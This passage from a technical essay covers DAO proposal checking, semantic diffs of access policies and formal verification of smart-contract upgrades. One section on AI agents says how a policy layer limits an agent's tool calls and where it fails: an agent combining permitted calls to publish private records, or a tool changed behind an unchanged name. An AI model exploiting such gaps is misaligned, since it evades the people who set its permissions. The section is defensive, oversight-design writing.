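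That 4% was a single case, so the test must have covered about 25 proposals. With one success in 25, the true rate could be as high as 20%. The four kinds of instruction were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who could see the defence would look for other kinds.

### What a simulation at submission can miss

The detector runs the code that exists just after submission, so it would have missed the replacement of the Tornado Cash proposal in 2023. Cai and colleagues do not test such a case, but this follows from their method. On the fork, the approved address would still have held the original contract, and the trace would have shown that contract's behaviour. The detector might have flagged the proposal for some other reason, but it could not have shown the theft. The same applies to any payload that depends on a price or setting that somebody can change after the simulation.

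The obvious remedy is to run the simulation again shortly before execution and compare the two traces. A proposer who controls the timing may still be able to change something after the last simulation, so the governance contract would also need a hash check like the one Tornado Cash's developers drafted, but covering every contract in the trace.

The filter may hide other harmful effects. Some governance contracts run the whole payload through delegatecall, as those of Tornado Cash and Beanstalk did. If the filter discards everything inside a delegatecall, it could discard the attack too. Cai and colleagues include delegatecall in their list of high-risk operations, so the model might still flag the call itself, but it would have no record of what the call did.

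A list of function calls also leaves out changes that a contract makes directly to storage. The Bybit attackers replaced a wallet's code this way, through a function they had named "transfer". Moving an ordinary token requires a call to the token's own contract, and the trace shows that call under its usual name. An attacker can change an owner or a balance by writing to storage without such a call, but the change would appear in the list of storage changes that Optimism's signers check.

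### Fei DAO: an attack or a delivery?

The detector can also correctly flag a mismatch that its users then misinterpret. Cai and colleagues' main example of a hidden takeover is a proposal to Fei DAO, better known as Tribe DAO. According to its description, the DAO would sell 34,038 vlAURA tokens to a buyer called Fishy for 94,000 DAI (about $94,000). In simulation, the proposal called changeProxyAdmin, which gives someone else control of a proxy. Cai and colleagues conclude that an attacker had disguised a takeover as a routine sale.

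A more innocent explanation is that Tribe DAO was winding down and selling its assets, some of which it could not simply send to a buyer. Olympus DAO's *OIP-115*, a proposal to buy Tribe's holding of a token called veBAL, describes the veBAL as "locked and non-transferable". But Tribe could transfer ownership of the contract that controlled the veBAL, so a buyer would get the tokens by getting the contract.

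Tribe later arranged to sell its veBAL to Aave Companies, a software developer. Tally's *TIP-121c* describes the sale as a "transfer" of 112,000 veBAL by the protocol, although veBAL could not be transferred in the ordinary sense. The buyer was to put a million DAI into escrow, in a wallet shared by Aave Companies, Balancer DAO and a representative of Tribe. Cai and colleagues also count this proposal as a disguised change of control, but an attacker would be unlikely to put a million dollars into escrow first.

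The vlAURA sale seems to follow the same pattern. vlAURA is a "vote-locked" form of another token, AURA. Tribe's members had also discussed such sales in public, and Goverland, a site that follows DAO votes, lists an advisory vote on whether to invite offers for both veBAL and vlAURA. If the DAO could not send the vlAURA directly, changing the administrator of the contract that held it may have been the agreed way to deliver it.

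This doesn't prove that the proposal was innocent. Cai and colleagues write that the new administrator's address belonged to an attacker and that the project confirmed the case, but they do not give the address or identify the proxy. They verified cases at inactive projects through security firms and public channels such as Discord, and it is unclear exactly what anyone at Tribe confirmed. If the proxy held only the vlAURA and the new address belonged to Fishy or to an escrow wallet, the DAO was delivering what it had sold, but if the proxy controlled the rest of the protocol, Cai and colleagues are right.

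A delivery seems more likely on the available evidence. The description would still not match the code, because a voter could not have learned from the quoted text that the DAO was handing over a contract. A better description would have explained that the tokens were locked and that the buyer would therefore receive the contract holding them. But the omission looks like the kind that Cai and colleagues call irresponsible rather than an attempted takeover.

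The same doubt applies to two of their other examples of evasion. In the first, proposals at Flux and Ondo with "Decentralize Oracles" in the title had payloads that called a function named acceptOwnership. In the usual design, an owner nominates a successor, who completes the handover by calling that function. If these contracts worked that way, the DAO gained control by making the call, as one would expect from a proposal to decentralise. In the second, proposals to update a member's address on the Kroma Security Council had payloads that destroyed and created membership tokens, which the descriptions did not mention. A council that records membership with tokens might well update an address by destroying the token at the old address and creating another at the new one.

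In all these cases, the proposer described the purpose but not the steps. A detector that requires the description to mention every step will flag many honest proposals of this kind, and someone who doesn't know how the contracts work may then mistake the steps for an attack. If Cai and colleagues made that mistake here, their count of 69 malicious proposals is too high.

A reviewer can't tell from function names whether a proposal matches its description, because the same call to changeProxyAdmin can hand a contract to its buyer or let an attacker steal a treasury. The reviewer needs to know who could control each contract before and after the proposal.

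## Access policies: computing what a change newly permits

An access policy is a widely used kind of rule that determines which people or programs may perform which actions on which data. For example, it might let students read an exam but not the answers. Software can already compare the old and new versions of a policy and compute which requests an edit newly permits and which it newly forbids. The result is a semantic diff, which compares what the two versions do, whereas an ordinary diff compares only their text.

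### Margrave

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues built Margrave, an early tool of this kind, and described it in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005). They imagined an employee who finds sensitive information on his company's public web page and tells the administrator, who hurriedly edits the policy. When the employee reloads the page, the information is gone, but he doesn't know what else the edit changed.

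The main example is a university's rules on grades. Faculty may view and assign both internal and external grades, and students may receive external ones. The university then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades, but a careless policy author gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave compares the two versions and lists eight combinations of role, action and grade type that only the new policy permits. The four new permissions, to view or assign internal or external grades, are each listed twice, once for teaching assistants who are also students and once for those who aren't.

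Four of the eight lines mention external grades. Anyone who knew the edit's purpose would see that something had gone wrong, even if nobody had written a rule about assistants and external grades. Fisler and colleagues stress this advantage because organisations rarely write down every rule they care about.

A later edit in the same example lets the families of faculty take courses. The comparison shows that some of the new permissions involve people who are both faculty and faculty family, such as a professor married to another professor. That person could then both receive and assign external grades.

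Margrave stores each policy as a decision diagram, a compact flow chart that leads from yes-or-no facts about a request to a decision. It combines the old and new diagrams into one that gives both policies' decisions for every request. Fisler and colleagues tested this on the policy of a working conference-management system. The policy had 50 yes-or-no variables, which allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, and the comparison took two milliseconds.

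### Two searches

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, applied the idea on a much larger scale with a tool called Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain how it works. An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny. It grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches and no "deny" statement does. For a request *r*, which records who is asking, the action, the resource and details such as the network address, the policy becomes the formula

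P(*r*) = (A₁(*r*) ∨ A₂(*r*) ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁(*r*) ∨ D₂(*r*) ∨ …).

Each A is true when an "allow" statement matches *r*, and each D is true when a "deny" statement does. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not".

If O is the formula for the old policy and N the formula for the new one, a full comparison takes two searches:

newly permitted: N(*r*) ∧ ¬O(*r*)

newly forbidden: O(*r*) ∧ ¬N(*r*)

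An SMT solver carries them out. This program either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are sets of rules for reasoning about numbers, strings of text and so on. The solver's two answers together give one of four verdicts.

| Newly permitted request | Newly forbidden request | Verdict on the new policy |
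|---|---|---|
| None exists | None exists | Equivalent |
| Found | None exists | More permissive |
| None exists | Found | Less permissive |
| Found | Found | Incomparable |

A simulation of a DAO's proposal shows what happens from one starting state. When a solver proves that a policy change permits no previously denied request, the proof covers every request anyone could make.

### A one-word edit and a long rewrite

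The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Backes and colleagues give the example of a queue where programs leave messages for one another. The original policy lets anyone send a message if the request names "mytopic" as its source. An editor then puts the word ForAllValues in front of the condition. Suppose a different editor instead replaces the single statement with three, without adding ForAllValues.

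| Version | Statements |
|---|---|
| Original | Allow anyone to send if the source equals mytopic |
| One-word edit | Allow anyone to send if, for all values, the source equals mytopic |
| Long rewrite | Allow anyone to send; deny if the request names no source; deny if the source is anything but mytopic |

Let E mean that the request names a source, and let S be that source. For requests to send a message, the formulas are

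original: E ∧ (S = mytopic)

one-word edit: ¬E ∨ (S = mytopic)

long rewrite: ¬[¬E ∨ (E ∧ S ≠ mytopic)].

ForAllValues sounds like a stricter test. But a statement about all values is true when there are no values, just as "all her yachts are blue" is true of a woman who owns no yachts. A request that names no source therefore passes. If the solver searches for a request that the edited policy permits and the original does not, it returns something like this:

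| Field | Solver's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | Any stranger |
| Action | Send a message |
| Resource | The queue |
| Source | None given |

Anyone can now write to the queue by leaving out the source. A search for requests that the original policy allows but the edited policy denies finds none, so the edited policy is more permissive than the original.

The rewrite is equivalent to the original, though it looks far more alarming because it begins by allowing everyone to send and adds two new statements. Its formula simplifies to E ∧ (S = mytopic), the same as the original's, so both searches find nothing.

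| Request to send a message | Original | One-word edit | Long rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source is mytopic | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Source is something else | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| No source given | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

An administrator who tested the edited policy with one good source and one bad one would get the right answer both times. To find the problem, he would also have to test a request with no source.

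### Why the solver can answer

No procedure can decide, for every pair of ordinary programs, whether they behave alike. The comparison works for policies because their languages leave out most of what makes programs hard to analyse. AWS policies, for example, have no loops or arithmetic. Fisler and colleagues make the same point about Margrave, which covers only part of its policy language, XACML. Working with a restricted kind of program let them compute more informative differences than tools for general-purpose code can.

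Even so, the problem Zelkova solves is hard in theory, because AWS policies contain wildcards, such as "every file whose name begins with cs240". Backes and colleagues report that these make the problem PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases may take impractically long. Real policies are usually much easier. In a sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It gives each question to several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If they run out of time, or the policy has a feature Zelkova can't handle, it returns "unknown", which a reviewer should not treat as a pass.

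Amazon later designed a policy language, Cedar, with this sort of analysis in mind. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that policies in the language have no side effects, their order makes no difference, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". Policies are translated into solver formulas in such a way that if the solver finds no difference between two versions, there is none, and if it finds one, a real request would show it. The resulting questions are always decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that can settle each one. In the paper's tests, translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

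One example of the comparison uses a to-do list application. One policy lets any user create lists and see their own, and another forbids interns to create lists. An editor simplifies the policies by deleting the ban and adding an exception for interns to the first policy. The solver finds a request that only the old version permits, in which an intern named aaron asks to see his own lists. The ban had applied only to creating lists, but the exception also applies to seeing them. Limiting the exception to creating lists makes the two versions equivalent. The editor wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and a reviewer could easily have approved the change.

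Reading a Cedar policy without running it can be misleading. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, so a ban that causes an error does not apply to that request. For example, a rule that forbids opening files marked secret would cause an error on a file that has no such mark, and another rule might then let the request through. Cedar includes an optional validator that catches most such errors in advance by comparing policies with a list of the attributes each kind of file or user has.

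### Access Analyzer

Most AWS customers who compare two versions of a policy do so with IAM Access Analyzer, which uses Zelkova. (IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is the AWS permissions system.) AWS Security Blog's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* demonstrates the CheckNoNewAccess check. The existing policy lets a user start and stop virtual servers labelled with his own name. The new policy names the same two actions but drops the label condition, so the check returns FAIL.

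The customer chooses which policy to compare the new one with. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* calls this the reference policy and gives the existing version as one possibility. It can also be a fixed ceiling that allows everything except a few dangerous permissions. An edit that grants new access within that ceiling will pass, so a company that wants to hear about every new permission has to compare with the existing version as well.

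In the blog's longer example, the checks run automatically when a developer proposes a change to a shared code repository, and the results appear as a comment on the proposal. A related check looks for specific sensitive actions, here deleting a database table. The check detects that the developer's policy permits this action, even though a text search for "DeleteTable" would miss it because the policy allows every database action beginning with "Delete" without naming them individually.

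The pipeline keeps the reference policy in a separate storage folder. Anyone who can edit that folder could expand the access the reference policy allows and then submit a policy within the new limit, so changes to the reference policy need at least as much review as changes to the policies it limits.

People can also run the check by hand while editing a policy. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, they can open a tab and press a button, and the service highlights any statement that grants new access. The step is optional and AWS charges for each check. In the queue example, the highlight would lead a reviewer to the right line, but he might need some time to work out from ForAllValues who could now get in. With the concrete request, he would see this at once. In 2018, Backes and colleagues listed showing such requests to users as future work.

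The check for new access also does not detect edits that only remove access. An edit that locked every legitimate user out of a hospital's records would pass, since it permits nothing new.

Reported usage has grown quickly, though the figures measure different things. In 2018, Backes and colleagues reported that Zelkova was called between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. The abstract of a later talk, *Zelkova*, gives a figure of over a billion solver queries a day, although the figure in the talk's title is only "100 Million+". NWQuantum's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion calls a day to one solver, cvc5, across Access Analyzer and other Amazon products. In 2026, Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* claimed billions of queries a day across all the production services of the company's Automated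 Reasoning Group.

These figures don't count comparisons between two versions of a policy separately. Many of the queries check something simpler, such as whether a storage folder is open to the public, and a question sent to several solvers may count several times. Still, the figures show that the method is fast and reliable enough for routine use.

The comparison also doesn't depend on Amazon's own software. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, another conference talk, presents a simplified version that its speakers built from the published account of Zelkova, because some customers could not use Zelkova directly to check policies before deployment.

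### Comparing new access with the description

Most amendments are supposed to permit something new, so a warning that a policy grants new access doesn't help a reviewer much in telling honest proposals from dishonest ones.

Suppose a proposal's description is "Let the auditors read the invoices", but its payload also lets contractors delete them. A solver asked for one example of a newly permitted request might return an auditor reading an invoice. The reviewer expected that request, so he approves the change. A dishonest proposer could exploit this by including an innocent permission alongside the harmful one.

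The remedy is to write the announced permission as a formula too. If G(*r*) is true only for auditors reading invoices, the solver can search for

N(*r*) ∧ ¬O(*r*) ∧ ¬G(*r*),

a request that is newly permitted and that the description does not cover. It would return a contractor deleting an invoice. If it found nothing, everything new would fall within the description. The description also doesn't mention taking any permission away, so the search for newly forbidden requests should come back empty as well. Together the two empty results establish the frame condition that Bybit's signers lacked, namely that nothing else changes.

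Existing tools can do much of this. Margrave lets users check whether the difference between two versions of a policy obeys a rule, for example that an edit does not change access to external grades. An AWS customer could compare the new policy with a reference policy consisting of the old policy plus the announced permission.

Somebody still has to turn the description into G. A reviewer should do it, because the proposer could make G as broad as he likes. The reviewer should send back any description too vague to turn into a formula, such as "Improve access for the finance team." Writing G is a fairly small task, because it covers one sentence of the description, while the policy may run to hundreds of lines.

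Subtracting the changes that the description covers also helps when the full list is too long to read. Margrave printed eight lines for one new role. An edit that let ten roles perform twenty actions on a thousand folders would produce 200,000. Fisler and colleagues acknowledged that their raw output was not ready for ordinary users and suggested removing redundant lines and grouping the rest. The slides for a later version, *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, recommend that analysts "prefer examples to proofs". Examples are easier to understand, but a few of them can leave out the change that matters. Subtraction leaves a much shorter list, which is empty if the proposal is honest.

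### Rules and data outside the edited policy

A correct comparison of two versions of a policy can still be misleading about who gains access, because a system may combine several policies before it decides. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two AWS accounts. A role called Ace in account 111 has a policy that lets it read a storage folder called Photo in account 222. Photo has no policy of its own, so AWS refuses Ace's requests. Photo's owner then adds a policy that grants access to account 111, and Ace can now read the folder.

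Comparing Photo's policy before and after would show new access for account 111 but not for Ace. The owner may not know that Ace exists. Ace gains access because account 111 passes on the access it has received, and neither policy shows this on its own.

Barnett and colleagues therefore built a tool that uses Zelkova to analyse each policy and models how AWS combines them. They tested the model on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and it agreed with the real system every time. The tests also exposed two unusual cases that Amazon's public documentation, which customers had been using to write their policies, had not fully captured. Amazon has since improved the documentation.

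One team at Amazon uses the tool before changing organisation-wide policies, to check that the change won't permit anything that should stay forbidden or remove access that applications need. In 2025 the tool handled about two million requests a week, all from inside Amazon, and the company was working on versions for customers.

A change in data can also change what a policy permits. In Cutler and colleagues' to-do application, one rule lets a user see a list if he belongs to the list's group of readers. When a user named andrew adds the interns' team to that group for his list, every intern can see the list, though nobody has edited a policy. Cedar's analysis accounts for this by searching over possible group memberships as well as possible requests. If it shows that two versions of a policy are equivalent, they permit the same requests whatever the groups contain.

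But comparing policies will not reveal a change to the groups they mention. A reviewer might approve a rule that lets administrators do anything because there are only two of them, and a week later somebody could add fifty more. Similarly, Tornado Cash members approved an address, and the attacker then changed the code at that address. An organisation that reviews its policies carefully needs to be just as careful about who can edit the groups in them.

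Some analyses also assume facts about the organisation. Margrave's users can specify that nobody is both a student and a faculty member, and the tool then leaves such people out of the results. Fisler and colleagues point out that managers have to make sure these assumptions hold. If the university later hires a student to teach a course, results that relied on the assumption may no longer be right.

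### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as search files or send email. A company can place software between the agent and its tools to enforce an access policy. The software checks each call and refuses any that the policy forbids, whatever text or reasoning led the model to make it.

Amazon sells such a system, called Policy, as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The policies are written in Cedar, which AWS says is now a "Sandbox" project of the CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source software. According to Amazon Science, teams can say in ordinary language which tools and data an agent may use, and the system checks policies in milliseconds.

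Ordinary language makes these rules easier to write, but it also brings back the gap between a description and a payload. A manager might write "Let the support agent open documents about the customer it is helping", and the translation into Cedar might leave out the condition about the customer. The manager would remember her own sentence, while the software enforced the faulty rule. A semantic diff could catch this before the rule took effect. A solver comparing the new policy with the old one might return this call:

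| Field | Newly permitted call |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | The support agent |
| Tool | Open a document |
| Document | An employee's medical record |

The manager wouldn't need to read Cedar to see that the rule was wrong. If someone wrote the sentence separately as a formula G, the solver would also leave out the calls she had meant to allow.

However, this comparison of permissions can miss harm that an agent could do by combining permissions that each look harmless. Suppose an agent may already read customers' records, and an amendment lets it post to the company's public website. The diff correctly shows posting as the one new permission, but not that the agent can now publish the records, because the policy applies to each call separately. Fisler and colleagues recommend combining policy analysis with a study of where information flows inside the program, but that is difficult when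 a language model determines what happens to the information.

The solver also takes into account only a tool's name and the details of the call. If the policy permits a tool called "send report" and the tool's developer changes where the reports go, the policy stays the same and the diff is empty. The problem is worse with a tool that runs any program the agent writes, because a single line in the diff then covers everything such a program could do on that computer.

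## Contract upgrades: proving that old guarantees still hold

In September 2021, members of Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency on Ethereum, approved an upgrade that paid some users far too much. The proposer hadn't seen this effect himself, so he wasn't hiding it. He had published the code and described it in detail, and other developers had reviewed it.

### Compound's Proposal 62

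Compound rewards its users with COMP, a token that also carries votes. It runs a separate market for each cryptocurrency, and each market used to pay COMP to lenders and borrowers at the same rate. Loewen's *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, the description that voters read, said that Proposal 62 would allow separate rates and fix three bugs. It also credited Compound Labs, the company that built the service, with reviewing, and said the changes had been live on a test network for nearly a month. The proposal passed by 729,781 votes to none (Compound, 2021), and the upgrade took effect on 29 September.

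The contract keeps an index for each market, which rises as the market pays rewards, and records the index at which it last paid each user. It then computes

new reward = (market's index − user's index) × user's balance.

Indexes are supposed to start at 10³⁶, but some markets that paid no rewards still had an index of 0, and so did their users. The upgrade raised those markets to 10³⁶ and left the users at 0. The code was meant to treat a user index of 0 as 10³⁶, but it did so only if the market's index was greater than 10³⁶, and in these markets it was exactly 10³⁶.

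| | Market's index | User's index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 10³⁶ | 10³⁶ | 0 |
| Actual | 10³⁶ | 0 | 10³⁶ |

BlockSec's *[The Butterfly Effect] The Compound Security Incident Caused by a Bugfix* (2021) lists six affected markets and one user who received 4,466 COMP, worth about $1.3 million, in a single transaction. Rekt quotes Kurt Barry, who traced the error to two places where the code used ">" instead of ">=".

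The developers had tested the upgrade. According to *Split Test Case*, the record of the code change, one test covered users whose index was still zero. But that test seems to have included only markets that had just received a new reward rate. Rewards push a market's index above its starting value, and the comparison then works.

Software that checks a proposal's actions against its description, like the language-model detector, would probably not have flagged Proposal 62. The payload made two calls to replace the contract's code, as the description disclosed. The overpayments happened later, when users claimed their rewards.

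By mid-October, Compound counted 163,000 COMP that users had wrongly claimed and returned, 130,000 still in the contract, and about 200,000 outstanding. Tally Newsletter valued the outstanding tokens at around $60 million and all the tokens at risk, including those that were returned or never left the contract, at up to $140 million. Fortune (2021) reported that Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, first threatened users with legal action, then called his own approach "bone-headed".

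Members could not stop the payments quickly, because every change had to go through seven days of review, voting and timelock. Nobody had noticed the problem during Proposal 62's own timelock. Within hours of the discovery, somebody submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched rewards off. Its proposer cancelled it on 6 October, after the vote, because it would have broken other services that claim COMP automatically for their customers. Proposal 64 repaired the contract on 8 October, nine days after the faulty upgrade. By then, more COMP had flowed into the contract from a reserve.

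OpenZeppelin (2020) audited the original reward code and noted that a supplier's index changes from 0 to the starting value the first time the supplier uses the contracts. Proposal 62 broke this rule for some users. The rule was a remark in an audit report, and no program checked new versions against it.

### Writing a guarantee that a program can check

Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Specification is Law*, propose that developers write such rules as formulas and that no upgrade take effect until a program has proved that the new code obeys them. The formulas come in three kinds. A precondition must hold before a function runs, a postcondition must hold after it finishes, and an invariant must hold between calls. For a simple token contract with a function that transfers *v* tokens to somebody else, they might look like this:

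| Kind | Condition |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The sender holds at least *v* tokens |
| Postcondition | The sender's balance falls by *v* and the recipient's rises by *v* |
| Postcondition (frame condition) | No other balance changes |
| Invariant | All balances add up to the total supply |

A verifier checks each function separately. It assumes that the invariant holds in the starting state *s*, works out the state *s′* that the code would produce from an input *x*, and searches for a solution to

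Inv(*s*) ∧ *s′* = run(*s*, *x*) ∧ ¬(Post(*s*, *x*, *s′*) ∧ Inv(*s′*)).

A solution is a call that breaks a guarantee. If an upgrade quietly kept 1% of every transfer for the developer, the solver could return a transfer of 100 tokens in which the recipient gets 99. If there is no solution, the guarantees hold for every successful call.

This formula has no precondition. In an ordinary program, the programmer can ensure that every call to a function meets its precondition, but anyone can call a smart contract's public functions with any input. Antonino and colleagues therefore drop preconditions and require the postcondition to hold whenever a call succeeds. The contract itself has to check the sender's balance and cancel the call if the balance is too low.

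Such proofs can find errors that are easy to overlook. The researchers' example is a small wallet contract. In one faulty version, the withdrawal function pays a customer before reducing his recorded balance, and the payment lets the customer's own contract run code. That code can make another withdrawal before the balance is updated, and empty the wallet. The verifier detects this error. Attackers used a similar bug to take $53 million of ether from The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum.

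### The trusted deployer

Antonino and colleagues put a service called the trusted deployer between developers and the blockchain. A developer submits a specification and a contract. The deployer checks that the two list the same variables and public functions, adds the specification's conditions to the code, and runs a verifier called solc-verify. If the proof succeeds, the deployer puts the contract on Ethereum behind a proxy. In the prototype, the proxy accepts new logic only if a registry lists it under the original specification. The developer can keep changing the code under a specification that stays fixed for the contract's life.

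The deployer runs outside the blockchain because verification takes more computing than Ethereum allows in a block. Users therefore have to trust whoever operates it. Antonino and colleagues were working on a version that runs on protected hardware, which would reduce the need for that trust.

The tests covered 50 versions of contracts from 12 public code repositories: 32 followed ERC20, the standard for ordinary tokens, and 18 followed ERC1155, for contracts that manage several kinds of token. The verifier reported errors in 12 versions and reached no conclusion on one. Each check took less than ten seconds. In one contract, a function for making several transfers at once required its lists of tokens and amounts to have different lengths, although the lengths must match. In another project, the first four of 30 versions contained an error that would have led the deployer to reject them,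 though the developers seem to have corrected it the same day.

One version of Uniswap's token code does not reduce a spender's allowance if the allowance is the largest number the contract can store. This breaks the formal specification, and Antonino and colleagues count it as a bug. But the exception is deliberate, and many token contracts treat that number as an unlimited allowance. A failed proof shows that the code does not match the specification, and somebody still has to decide which one to change.

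### Refinement

A permanent specification is too rigid for most organisations. The follow-up by Sampaio, Antonino and colleagues, in *Safe evolution of smart contracts*, allows the specification to change if the new version refines the old one, meaning that it still meets every guarantee the old one required. In the simplest case this takes three implications:

old precondition ⇒ new precondition

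new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition

new invariant ⇒ old invariant

Suppose a token's specification requires callers to transfer at most 1,000 tokens at a time and promises a fee of no more than 1%.

| Proposed change | Refinement? |
|---|---|
| Accept transfers of up to 5,000 | Yes, callers have less to comply with |
| Cap the fee at 0.5% | Yes, the promise is stronger |
| Accept only transfers of up to 500 | No, a caller could rely on sending 1,000 |
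| Cap the fee at 2% | No, the promise is weaker |

Refinement protects a caller who relies on the old specification, but not someone who relied on other people's calls being restricted. If "only the owner may withdraw" is a precondition, an amendment that lets anyone withdraw counts as a refinement, because it requires less of the caller. The restriction has to be a postcondition, "if a withdrawal succeeded, the owner requested it". Antonino and colleagues do this for ERC1155, where a transfer has the postcondition that the caller owned the tokens or had the owner's approval.

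Sampaio and colleagues allow an upgrade to add functions, but a new function has no old postcondition to meet. Even if every old function's postcondition requires it to leave third parties' balances unchanged, an upgrade could add a function called "seize" that takes those balances without violating any of the postconditions. Members who want protection from this need a guarantee that applies to every function, including future ones, such as "a balance falls only with its owner's approval".

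If an upgrade also reorganises stored data, the developer has to supply one function that relates the new data to the old and another that converts the data already on the blockchain. Compound's upgrade failed at the conversion because it converted the markets' indexes but not the users'. A proof that considered only a newly created contract could have missed this error, so the proof has to cover every state that the old version might have left behind.

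### Using the old version as the specification

Writing a full specification takes time, and many contracts don't have one. If an upgrade should change nothing that users can see, the old code can serve as the specification. This method is called regression verification. *JBMC* (2023), a paper about a checking tool for Java, shows the basic setup. A short test program gives both versions the same input and asserts that their outputs are equal, and the tool looks for an input that makes the assertion false. In the paper's example, the tool confirms that two ways of computing the absolute value of a signal are equivalent.

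*Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of equivalence. Full equivalence requires both versions to finish on the same inputs and return the same outputs, including any wrong ones. Partial equivalence compares them only on inputs where the old version finishes. Conditional equivalence requires them to agree only where the old version already had some desired property. An upgrade that fixes a bug can therefore be conditionally equivalent to the old version, but not fully equivalent.

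The method uses a language model to propose short summaries of what a program's functions do, so the verifier doesn't have to reanalyse a function each time it is called. The verifier first checks each summary against the old code. A vague summary may prevent the tool from finishing a proof, but it can't make a faulty version pass.

Tools of this kind for Ethereum are recent. In early 2025, *Towards Secure Program Partitioning for Smart Contracts with LLM's In-Context Learning* (2025) reported only one known tool that could compare functions, made by the verification company Certora. It handled only "pure" functions, which neither read nor change a contract's storage. Certora has since built Concord, which compares whole contracts in bytecode, the compiled form that Ethereum runs. Toman (2025) describes using it to confirm that a language model has simplified a contract without changing its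 behaviour on the blockchain.

In April 2026 Certora asked Aave, a lending service that competes with Compound, to help fund Concord's development. Certora's *[ARFC] Strengthening Upgrade Safety* (2026) says the tool checks whether two contracts make the same storage changes, external calls and event records, and gives a counterexample if they don't. Four sponsors would pay $50,000 each, and the Ethereum Foundation would match the total. Aave's members backed the payment in a preliminary vote with none against. *LEGO Grant Proposal*, a similar request to the Lido project, focuses on compiler upgrades, which can turn unchanged source code into different bytecode.

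Concord suits upgrades that should make no visible difference. Most governance proposals are supposed to make one.

### What auditors check for Aave

For Aave's proposals, auditors rely mainly on human review supported by software. Certora committed to having a team examine each payload within three and a half days, confirm it does what its description says, and check for unwanted effects on code that should stay unchanged. The last check is an informal frame condition. Separately, Aave's developers write rules for the lending code, and Certora tries to prove them.

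Certora's *Monthly Update* (2025) for April lists 21 proposals reviewed, all of them approved. But BGD, which develops software for Aave, found after deployment that one of a proposal's three payloads was misconfigured. The two firms confirmed that cancelling only this payload would be safe, then had it cancelled. The *Monthly Update* for August lists 14 reviews, one of which required action short of cancellation.

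Since March 2026, Aave's proposals have also gone through a system called Checkpoint. According to Aave Labs' *Introducing Aave Checkpoint*, language-model agents compare every parameter in the payload with the specification that members approved, and examine a simulation of the state changes. At least two people must then check the findings and approve them. Aave Labs has not published the code, so outsiders can't measure how much Checkpoint misses. The process is thorough by the standards of the DAOs described so far, but it relies on simulation and judgement rather than proof.

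### Why some questions have no answer

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that settles every case. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. To see this for equivalence, suppose the old version returns 0 for every number *n*, while the new version runs some program M for *n* steps and returns 1 if M has finished and 0 if it hasn't. The two versions are equivalent exactly when M never finishes. A procedure that decided every equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

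An Ethereum transaction always stops once its fee runs out, so one could in principle test a contract on every input. Nobody can do this in practice, because a single number in a contract can have 2²⁵⁶ values, or about 10⁷⁷.

Tools for comparing access policies avoid the difficulty because policy languages are so limited, but tools for contracts have to set their own limits. Sampaio and colleagues had not yet dealt with loops. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) reports that Certora's main verifier, the Certora Prover, repeats loops only up to a fixed number of times. If that number is three, the verifier does not check what a payment function does with a fourth recipient. Certora says Concord covers "all possible executions", but the company plans to integrate Concord with the Prover, so the claim may hold only up to the same limit.

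A proof also depends on the software that produces it. Antonino and colleagues verify the source code, so users have to trust the compiler that turns it into bytecode. The Prover starts from the bytecode, but its users have to trust the program that translates it into a form the solver can use.

### What the specification leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only the properties in the specification. For a standard token's transfer function, Antonino and colleagues print conditions that include the change in the sender's and recipient's balances and an invariant about total supply. They omit the frame condition that no other balance changes, although they include one in their wallet example. An upgraded contract might therefore meet the printed conditions even if it also creates 1,000 tokens for its developer when Ann sends Bob 10.

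| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 40 |
| Bob | 20 | 30 |
| Developer | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total supply | 70 | 1,070 |

This version would satisfy the printed conditions, because Ann's and Bob's balances are right and the balances still add up to the total supply. Antonino and colleagues describe the invariant as keeping the number of tokens unchanged, but it only requires the sum of the balances to equal the total supply.

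It would be safer to have the verifier add a frame condition to every function automatically. The author would list what a function may change, and the proof would fail if the function changed anything else. If he forgot an item, an honest upgrade would fail, which would alert him to the omission. Without the automatic condition, he learns of an omission only when somebody exploits it.

Postconditions also leave a gap because they apply only to calls that succeed. A new version of the transfer function that cancelled every call would satisfy any postcondition, but nobody could move their tokens. Compound's Proposal 63 had a milder form of this fault, which would have made other services' transactions fail. To rule out such faults, the specification must also state when a call has to succeed, for example whenever the sender has enough tokens.

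### Declaring the difference

Refinement lets an organisation strengthen its guarantees but not relax them. If the members of a DAO vote to raise a fee cap from 1% to 2%, the new code will fail a proof against the old specification, as it should. The members need a way to make the change without giving up the other guarantees.

The proposer can declare the intended difference and have a verifier check the rest. Let D be the set of situations in which behaviour may change, and let Q be the new guarantee for those situations. The upgrade may convert the stored data *s* into a new form *m*(*s*). The verifier then has two things to prove:

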